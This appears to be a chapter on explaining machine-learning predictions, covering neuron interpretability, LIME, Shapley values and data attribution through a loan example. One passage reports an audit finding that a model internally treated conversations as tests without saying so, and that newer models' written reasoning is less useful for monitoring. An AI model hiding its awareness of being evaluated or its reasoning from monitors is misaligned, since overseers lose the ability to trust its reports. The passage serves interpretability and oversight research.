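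If concepts are directions, researchers have to find them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list, or dictionary, of directions d and describes each state h of a layer as a sum of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The dictionary usually has far more entries than the layer has neurons. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large amounts a, which cannot be negative, so most amounts are zero for any one input. With the three patterns above as the dictionary, the text about cats and cars should get roughly 1 for cats, 1 for cars and 0 for contracts, which is better than the result the simple test gave. Someone still has to read the texts that activate each entry and name it. The usual scores don't prove that the network learned an entry, because dictionaries fitted to untrained networks with random weights can also score well.

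To explain an output, researchers have to go beyond naming individual variables and look for a circuit, which consists of the variables that mattered and the connections between them. In the loan network, debt and being new feed the second neuron, which raises the predicted risk. We can check this by setting that neuron to zero, which researchers call ablation. The refused borrower's predicted risk then falls from 40% to 10%, so the neuron accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points.

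In a language model, the connections are harder to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two components can have a large weight between them yet never be active together, so the weight suggests a link that the network never uses. Researchers therefore trace circuits on particular inputs, working backwards from an output. They use gradients to estimate how much each earlier variable contributed, keep the largest contributions and test them by intervention. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built such a method using neurons, after finding that they are as sparse a set of building blocks as dictionary entries. If that holds generally, tracing a circuit doesn't require a dictionary.

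### A rhyme planned in advance

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined whether Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 chooses the rhyme for the second line of a couplet before it starts that line or when it reaches the end. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends in "rabbit".

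Their tool consists of two further copies of the model. The first receives the internal state at one layer and one token and writes a description of it in English. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards descriptions that make good reconstructions possible, and the researchers measure success as

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ variance of the states)

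A tool that always guessed the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers' tool scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score measures how much of the internal state the description preserves, not how much of the model's behaviour it explains.

At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit several times. To test whether this affected what the model wrote, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a state from each version and subtracted the original version's state from the edited version's to get a direction from the rabbit plan to the mouse plan. Then they added a multiple of this direction to the model's real state, only at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped ending the line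 with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". So the state at the line break influences the rhyme, but the description doesn't capture everything that produces it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost in the reconstruction. The experiment also doesn't show the steps between "grab it" and "rabbit", which a circuit would have to include.

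### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Until recently, most researchers thought that superposition made individual neurons a poor place to look for explanations. The 2023 Anthropic study supported this view. In the small language model it examined, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could interpret it. An OpenAI project that year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Turner and colleagues still started from this view in August 2026.

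Two months later, Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, rejected superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for it, including a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah had found in 2019. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The network was also unusually messy. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but when Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

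Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which examined each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Each side is called a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs turn out to be offshoots of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

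That example also shows how much the 90% figure depends on judgement. Someone who had not watched the neuron develop might count a spelling and a phrase as two things. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the definition of "one thing" and with how many weak activations one includes, and advises against treating it as precise.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on such judgements. They had AI agents describe each neuron, then tested whether another model could use the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The predictions were 95% accurate, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges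 and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron multiplies its value by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that a language model passes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics, but in both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

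In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

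The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts a neuron's jobs across all its inputs, while Shone and Dunlap count what it contributes on a single occasion. A neuron that did two unrelated jobs at different times could therefore pass their test. Their result also depends on the J-lens, a tool that translates internal states into words by averaging how small changes to a state affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions can corrupt this average and describe a more reliable version they developed.

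Both sides may be partly right. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that language models pack concepts together in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, like the halved signals for cats and cars. This would explain why directions are useful in one part of the model and neurons in another, but so far the argument is mainly theoretical.

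Readable neurons would still not guarantee a short explanation. Tigges and colleagues found that in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models and counted the neurons that each needed for one token. These are the results for four families of models:

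| Family | Size range (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3 it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%), but they have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises. The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6 excludes a part of the model that is active for every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including that part, by their own rule, raises the share of active neurons the model keeps to about 18%.

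The recent studies are strong evidence against the idea that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures. But if a model uses 286,000 neurons to choose one token, the list would be too long for a person to read even if every neuron had a clear label. A circuit for a narrow question can be much smaller, because it only needs the neurons that make the difference between two particular answers.

### Translation in place of a complete account

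Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. That team's long-term aim had been to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

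According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already bases some monitors of its deployed models on tools that do this, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The descriptions in the study of the couplet call for caution because they can contain false statements about the text the model is reading, which the researchers call confabulation. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. An investigator can use the descriptions to form a hypothesis and then test it another way, but the bank's reviewer could not cite one description on its own as the reason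 for a refusal.

Neurons can also help detect harmful text when nobody has labelled any examples yet. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons for this task by what activates them and what they contribute. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### A model's stated reasons

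A language model can also generate a reason for its answer. If the bank used one to assess applications, the model might write that the borrower was refused because of her high debt. That sentence is another output of the model, and it may not describe the computation behind the refusal. The bank can test the stated reason by changing only her debt and running the model again. If the result is still a refusal, her debt did not decide it. If the result is now an approval, her debt did matter, but the stated reason may still be incomplete because it omits that she is a new customer.

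Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a test of this kind when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages. One message that received a reply in Russian mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the cause. The descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

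Stated reasons can also be incomplete. In an audit of the same model before its release, the descriptions sometimes indicated that it was treating a conversation as a test, although it had written nothing to that effect. Nobody can check such a description directly, so the researchers compared descriptions across different transcripts. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for real tests than for ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the model represented something internally that its written text omitted. Showing that this suspicion changed any particular answer would take an intervention like the one on the rhyme.

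Such omissions may become more common. Lindsey reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

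## Naming the input features that mattered most

A bank that cannot read its model's internal variables can still change an applicant's features and run the model again. Attribution methods do this systematically and summarize the results as one number per feature. The two main ones are LIME, which fits a small linear formula to the model's predictions near one case, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Neither needs the model's parameters, so both work on forests, neural networks and models that a supplier keeps secret.

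### A linear formula around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain a model's prediction for one case, LIME makes altered copies of the case and gets the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear formula to these predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and its coefficients are the explanation.

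In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's prediction for copy z, and D is the distance between the copy and the original. The analyst sets the width σ, which determines how far away a copy can be and still count, and limits the number of features in g so that a person can read it. Copies of a text lack some of its words, and copies of a photograph have some patches greyed out.

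The refused borrower has two yes/no features, which allow four versions of her. Suppose LIME gives a weight of 1 to the real one, 1/2 to each version with one feature changed, and 1/4 to the version with both changed. The result is

predicted default = −8.3 + 20 × (high debt) + 25 × (new customer)

High debt adds 30 points for the new-customer versions, which have two thirds of the weight, so the coefficient for debt is 20. It would be 15 if the weights were equal, and would approach 30 if nearly all the weight were on the borrower herself. We can't tell from the loan records which width is right.

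The formula also estimates the refused borrower's risk at 36.7%, while the model estimates it at 40%. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME's formula systematically fails to match the model's prediction for the case it is explaining. Their method also produces a short linear formula but forces it to match that prediction. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, and the formula attributes −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history.

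LIME has helped people find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of new messages right. LIME showed that, for one message, the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the model's reliance on such words is a reason to distrust its 94% accuracy.

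They also describe where the method fails. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch of the picture accounts for the label. If a model's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear formula will represent it faithfully. They suggest reporting how well the formula fits the altered copies. That helps, but the loan formula accounts for 84% of the weighted variation and still gives a borrower with neither feature an impossible risk of −8.3%.

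### Dividing the prediction into shares

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used his solution to explain single predictions, with the feature values as the members. Suppose someone reveals a borrower's features one at a time. Each new feature moves the expected prediction, and its Shapley value is the average movement over all the orders in which the features could appear:

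φᵢ = (1 / d!) × Σ [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

The sum runs over all d! orders of the d features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Calculating v requires a rule for filling in the other features. One rule draws their values from the bank's 1,000 borrowers, regardless of the known features' values.

When nothing is known about the refused borrower, the expected prediction is the overall average, 10%. When only her high debt is known, there is a 60% chance of filling in "existing customer", which gives a prediction of 5%, and a 40% chance of filling in "new customer", which gives 40%, so the expected prediction is 19%. When only "new customer" is known, there is a 70% chance of filling in low debt, which gives 10%, and a 30% chance of filling in high debt, which gives 40%, so the expected prediction is also 19%. When both are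 known, the prediction is 40%.

| Order | Debt adds | New customer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then new | 9 | 21 |
| New, then debt | 21 | 9 |
| Average | 15 | 15 |

Each feature gets 15 points, and together they account for the 30 points between her prediction and the average.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one part is 1, to show why features need to be considered in different orders. Hiding either part leaves the answer unchanged, so a method that hides one feature at a time would assign no importance to either. Shapley values give each part 1/8. These shares add up to 1/4, the difference between the answer, 1, and its expected value, 3/4, if each part were equally likely to be 0 or 1.

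Shapley proved that his division is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, so are the shares.

These guarantees apply once somebody has chosen v, but the axioms don't determine that choice. For the refused borrower, four reasonable rules for filling in missing features give four answers:

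| Missing features come from | Nothing known | Debt known | New known | Debt's share | New's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 10% | 19% | 19% | 15 | 15 |
| Borrowers who share the known feature | 10% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 14.6 | 15.4 |
| All values, equally likely | 15% | 22.5% | 25% | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| A borrower with neither feature | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15 | 20 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the third rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, says that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

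Part of the 30 points comes from the interaction between high debt and being new. Because the method is symmetric, it splits that part equally between the two, which hides the fact that high debt is harmless on its own.

Exact calculation requires v for every set of features, which takes too long when there are many features, so the popular software package SHAP approximates. Its KernelSHAP method works with any model, and its TreeSHAP method is built for trees. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested KernelSHAP on a readable model whose true ranking of features was known. KernelSHAP put roughly 86% of the pairs of features in the right order with 25 samples and roughly 94% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% regardless of the number of samples. According to the study, LIME misidentified about half of the ten most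 important features, but its reported overlap score (0.45) corresponds to about six correct out of ten.

### Why a share is not a coefficient

Suppose another bank uses a simple additive score:

score = −6.4 + 21.4 × (high debt) + 25 × (new customer)

| Borrower | First bank's model | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither high debt nor new | 5% | −6.4 |
| High debt only | 5% | 15.0 |
| New customer only | 10% | 18.6 |
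| Both | 40% | 40.0 |

Like the first bank's model, the score averages 10 over the 1,000 borrowers and is 40 for the refused borrower. Her Shapley values are also the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a linear formula, each share is again the coefficient times a difference, here between the borrower's value and the average. Since 30% of borrowers have high debt and 40% are new, her shares are 21.4 × 0.7 = 15 for high debt and 25 × 0.6 = 15 for being new.

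But the score adds 21.4 points for every existing customer with high debt, even though debt has no effect for those customers in the records. The refused borrower gets the same explanation under both systems, so it can't be used to tell which system treats existing customers unfairly.

The explanation is also a poor guide to what she should do. Paying off the debt would lower her risk to 10% under the first bank's model and to 18.6% under the score, and both banks would grant the loan. But if she subtracts debt's 15 points from her 40%, she gets 25%, which is still above the bank's limit of 20%. She might conclude that paying off the debt would be pointless.

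A coefficient in an additive formula tells you how the prediction changes when the feature changes, whereas a Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the average for a reference group. If everyone in the reference group had high debt, the share for her debt would be zero, although paying it off would still lower her risk by 30 points. A feature can also get a nonzero share when removing it would change nothing. For an existing customer with high debt, the debt gets +4.5 points and being an existing customer gets −9.5, but the model would predict 5% with or without the debt. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because knowing about the debt changes the expected prediction when customer status is still unknown.

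### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree most about the first two rules in the table of filling-in rules. The first draws missing values from all borrowers and is called interventional because it breaks the link between known and missing features. The second, called observational or conditional, draws them only from borrowers who share the known feature. The two rules give nearly the same results for the refused borrower (15 and 15 versus 14.6 and 15.4) because debt and being new are only weakly related in the bank's records.

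The interventional and conditional rules disagree sharply when features are correlated. Model A from the extended loan table, for example, uses debt but ignores savings. The interventional rule gives savings zero points. Under the conditional rule, knowing that a borrower has no savings reveals the high debt, so savings and debt get 6.0 points each and being new gets 18.1. A refused customer who opened a savings account after reading this explanation would not change the model's decision.

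Some researchers reject the interventional rule because it runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as high debt with high savings, which the model wasn't trained on. Others reject the conditional rule because it gives credit to features the model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of rule depends on the purpose, and they test each rule where they expect it to work best. For a loan applicant, the explanation should be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the company LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule, and replaced the top features with their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking.

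For a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug response, the ranking should be true to the data. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of those genes. Their model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to the dropped ones. But the interventional ranking also improved when they replaced the lasso with a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. A biologist can therefore get much of the benefit by changing the model and keeping the simpler interventional rule.

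An explanation that is "true to the data" can still credit a feature that doesn't cause the outcome and isn't even associated with it. Suppose the bank's income column contains an error that varies by branch, and another column records the size of the error. The error has nothing to do with default, but a good model subtracts it from the recorded income. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME and both kinds of Shapley value give suppressors importance. This describes the model correctly, because the model uses the column, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the error predicts default.

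*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* therefore sets two minimum conditions for drawing conclusions about data from attributions. The signs of the attributions must match the direction of each feature's effect on the outcome, and their relative sizes must match the features' relative importance. The loan table fails the first condition because existing customers with high debt get a positive share for it, although they default no more often than other existing customers.

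### A proof that shares can mislead

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that such failures are a general problem. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a reference group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

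Suppose a person wants to use a share to decide whether a model's prediction rises or falls with income near one applicant. Call the chance of recognising a rising model its specificity and the chance of recognising a falling one its sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the share is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

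A feature's share of a prediction doesn't determine whether the prediction would rise or fall if that feature increased slightly. Suppose a model uses only income and predicts 30% for the applicant, compared with 10% on average. Completeness requires income's share to be the difference, 20 points. A second model could also predict 30% for her and average 10%, but with predictions that fall as income rises near hers, while the first model's rise. The two models would only need suitable predictions at incomes far from hers to keep both averages at 10%, and income would get 20 points in each.

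The theorem needs two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the reference group must include values outside the range the person is asking about. A numeric feature such as income qualifies, but a yes/no feature has too few values. Second, the possible models must include curves like the two above, as neural networks of moderate size do. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the usual methods describe their behaviour correctly.

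This result covers the worst case, so attributions might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, which makes sense because the questions were about small changes. No method did well on the images.

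Researchers do draw conclusions that the theorem shows are unreliable. In one study of cancer trials, they took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on enough altered cases to find out. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. For the refused borrower, one run with her debt set to "no" is enough.

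### Different methods, different lists

Rival models can rely on different features, and attribution methods can also disagree about a single model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One described a refused loan for which one method showed bankruptcy pushing the model towards refusal and another showed it pushing the model towards approval.

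The researchers then compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but that is a weak test, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which has twenty features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position.

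How closely the methods agreed on images depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of a photograph, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such explanations, and asked them to choose between the two. In 86% of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

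Some of this conflict is only apparent, because a LIME coefficient measures a slope and a Shapley value measures a share. The two can differ even when both are calculated correctly. For the refused borrower, LIME gives debt a coefficient of 20 and being new 25, while both Shapley values are 15. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how the two methods respond when numbers such as age are grouped into bands. When the grouping changed a prediction a lot, the Shapley value for age usually changed a lot too (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76), but the change in LIME's coefficient was only weakly related to the change in the prediction (about 0.10). One possible reason is that LIME's base number can absorb a general rise or fall in predictions.

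Noise may also explain why LIME and SHAP disagree. LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, and the study could not separate the effect of noise from that of the methods' different definitions of importance. An analyst can check for noise by repeating the run. More runs don't remove differences in definition, so the analyst has to know which quantity the reader needs.

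### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, call explanations statistics of functions. An attribution method reduces a complicated function to a short list, just as an average reduces a large dataset to one number. A statistic becomes useful once it has an interpretation, meaning a clear link to an intuitive question people have. They think the field has skipped the step of giving explanations such an interpretation.

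By this standard, a counterfactual explanation has an interpretation, because it shows what would have to change for the model to make a different prediction. Attribution methods are supposed to show which features are important, but their lists differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues compare attributions with p-values, which scientists often misread as the probability that a hypothesis is true, even though p-values have a precise interpretation. Attributions have no agreed meaning, so people are even more likely to misread them.

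An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model behaves more than the prediction alone does. The gradient of a decision tree fails this test. A tree makes the same prediction for every case in a group, so any tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

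A defender of Shapley values could interpret them as the only fair division of v, because no other division satisfies the four axioms. Bordt and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle. But v depends on which filling-in rule someone chooses, and even with the rule fixed, few borrowers ask how to divide v fairly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* interprets the interventional version more plainly, as how the prediction would change if someone forced the feature to its reference value. That is right for additive models, but for the refused borrower, setting debt to "no" changes the prediction by 30 points, while debt's Shapley value is 15.

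Chen and colleagues make a better defence by arguing that having several Shapley values is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper setting. This is compatible with what Bordt and colleagues want, provided that everyone who reports a value also states the setting. The bank could say, "Your predicted risk is 30 points higher than our average borrower's, and the model's two inputs contribute equally to the difference when we average over the order in which we consider them." That is accurate and might help a reviewer compare many refusals, but it is of little use to the borrower.

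*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends the use of post-hoc methods in science against the charges that they are approximate, unfaithful and likely to confirm what researchers already believe. It distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon the model describes. A scientist can treat an attribution as a hint about the phenomenon and test it by experiment, but someone refused a loan usually cannot test an attribution that way.

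At the other extreme, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) cites examples of misleading SHAP scores for several kinds of model and calls for reassessing the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. That seems justified for publications that used SHAP scores to infer the effect of changing a feature, or dismissed a feature because its score was near zero. It is less necessary for those that only reported how a model's predictions differ from their average.

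### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose testing an explanation by trying to reconstruct the model's predictions from it, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of importance. The reconstruction should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its features.

The researchers compare LIME and SHAP with two methods that draw a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when a feature is set to a given value for every case. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the effects of small changes in a feature among cases that already have similar values, which avoids unrealistic combinations. To turn LIME and SHAP into curves, the researchers average each feature's attributions over cases with similar values, after multiplying each LIME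 slope by the distance from the feature's average to get a contribution. They then add the curves together, fitting only the overall level.

For the refused borrower, the partial dependence curves of the bank's model add up to a risk of 26.8%, and the SHAP curves to 26.3%. Both are close to the linear regression's 25.6% and far from the model's 40% because, like the regression, they leave out the interaction. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce a model better than the sum of its partial dependence curves.

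The researchers tested the methods on 13 real datasets with four kinds of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of flexible model). They split each dataset 20 times, using some cases to build the curves and others to test them. The SHAP curves reproduced 80% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 71% for ALE, 70% for PDP and 54% for LIME. When the researchers rescaled each curve, LIME rose to 76% and SHAP only to 82%, which suggests that much of LIME's error came from getting the size of effects wrong.

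SHAP's advantage over PDP depends on the features being related to each other. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets but did slightly worse on all five artificial datasets with independent features, as the theorem predicts. The researchers also checked whether the curve-building step alone could account for the methods' performance. Curves built the same way from the models' raw predictions, with no explanation involved, did worse than those from SHAP, ALE and PDP.

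Eight of the real datasets have a yes/no outcome. For these, Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well each reconstruction predicts the outcome itself:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcome | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |
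| Always guessing the average | 0.500 |

The test has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. A method gets no credit for revealing interactions, and a list of forty small effects can score well even though nobody could use it. The researchers also left out one dataset because one model's partial dependence curves on it were so bad that they dominated the averages. The test also evaluates averaged curves, whereas a refused applicant receives individual shares. In the bank's model, the share for high debt is 15 points for new customers and 4.5 for existing ones, but the SHAP curve shows only their average, 8.

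Selbæk and Hammer then tested their own measure against those that other researchers use to grade explanations. They deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether each measure scored the intact version better. Theirs did so 97% of the time, about as often as the best established measure, which checks whether predictions change as the attributions imply. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on few features scored the damaged version better about two thirds of the time. Another measure, infidelity, usually gave the better score to an explanation whose curves had been shuffled so that each effect was matched to the wrong feature value.

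In one mode, the standard LIME program stores its coefficients in two places, with opposite signs. The researchers found that reading them from the more obvious place reverses the direction of every effect.

They think their results lean against Rudin's advice to use a readable model for important decisions, because the black box predicts best and its explanations contain nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model does. But the same table supports fitting the additive model when a lender needs an additive account of its decisions. That model predicts slightly better than any of the reconstructions, and its curves describe it exactly. The black box's advantage averages 0.017 AUC and comes at least partly from interactions, which the single-feature curves leave out.

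## Naming the groups of past cases behind a prediction

The model learned to treat high debt that way because 40 of the 100 past borrowers in the bank's records who were like the refused borrower defaulted. A list of important features doesn't show her this.

The size of the group matters as much as its default rate. If we treat the 100 borrowers as a random sample of such people, the 95% interval for their true default rate (the range of rates reasonably compatible with the sample) is about 30% to 50%, entirely above the bank's limit of 20%. With only 10 such borrowers and 4 defaults, the model would still predict 40%, but the interval would be about 17% to 69%. Because that interval extends below 20%, the bank could not rule out that people like her are an acceptable risk.

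Data attribution means estimating how much particular training cases changed a prediction. In *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023), Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues present it as a complement to SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables rather than the training cases.

### Predictions as weighted past outcomes

For many models, the division among rows can be exact. The prediction is a weighted sum of past outcomes,

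prediction = Σ wᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 if not. The simplest case is a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the k past cases most similar to the new one and averages their outcomes. As *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) sets out, each of those k cases has a weight of 1/k and every other case has a weight of zero.

Linear regression also has this form. Its weights are

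wᵢ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

where x lists the new borrower's features, xᵢ lists those of past borrower i, and X is the table of all past borrowers' features (each list also has a 1 for the intercept). *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (2025) interprets this weight as a measure of similarity between the two people, calculated after a transformation of the features.

The table adds up the weights in each group of past borrowers when three different models predict the refused borrower's risk.

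| Past borrowers | Default rate | Regression | Tree with four groups | Small forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither high debt nor new | 5% | −0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| High debt only | 5% | 0.48 | 0 | 0.22 |
| New customer only | 10% | 0.48 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 40% | 0.52 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Her predicted risk | | 25.6% | 40% | 24.7% |

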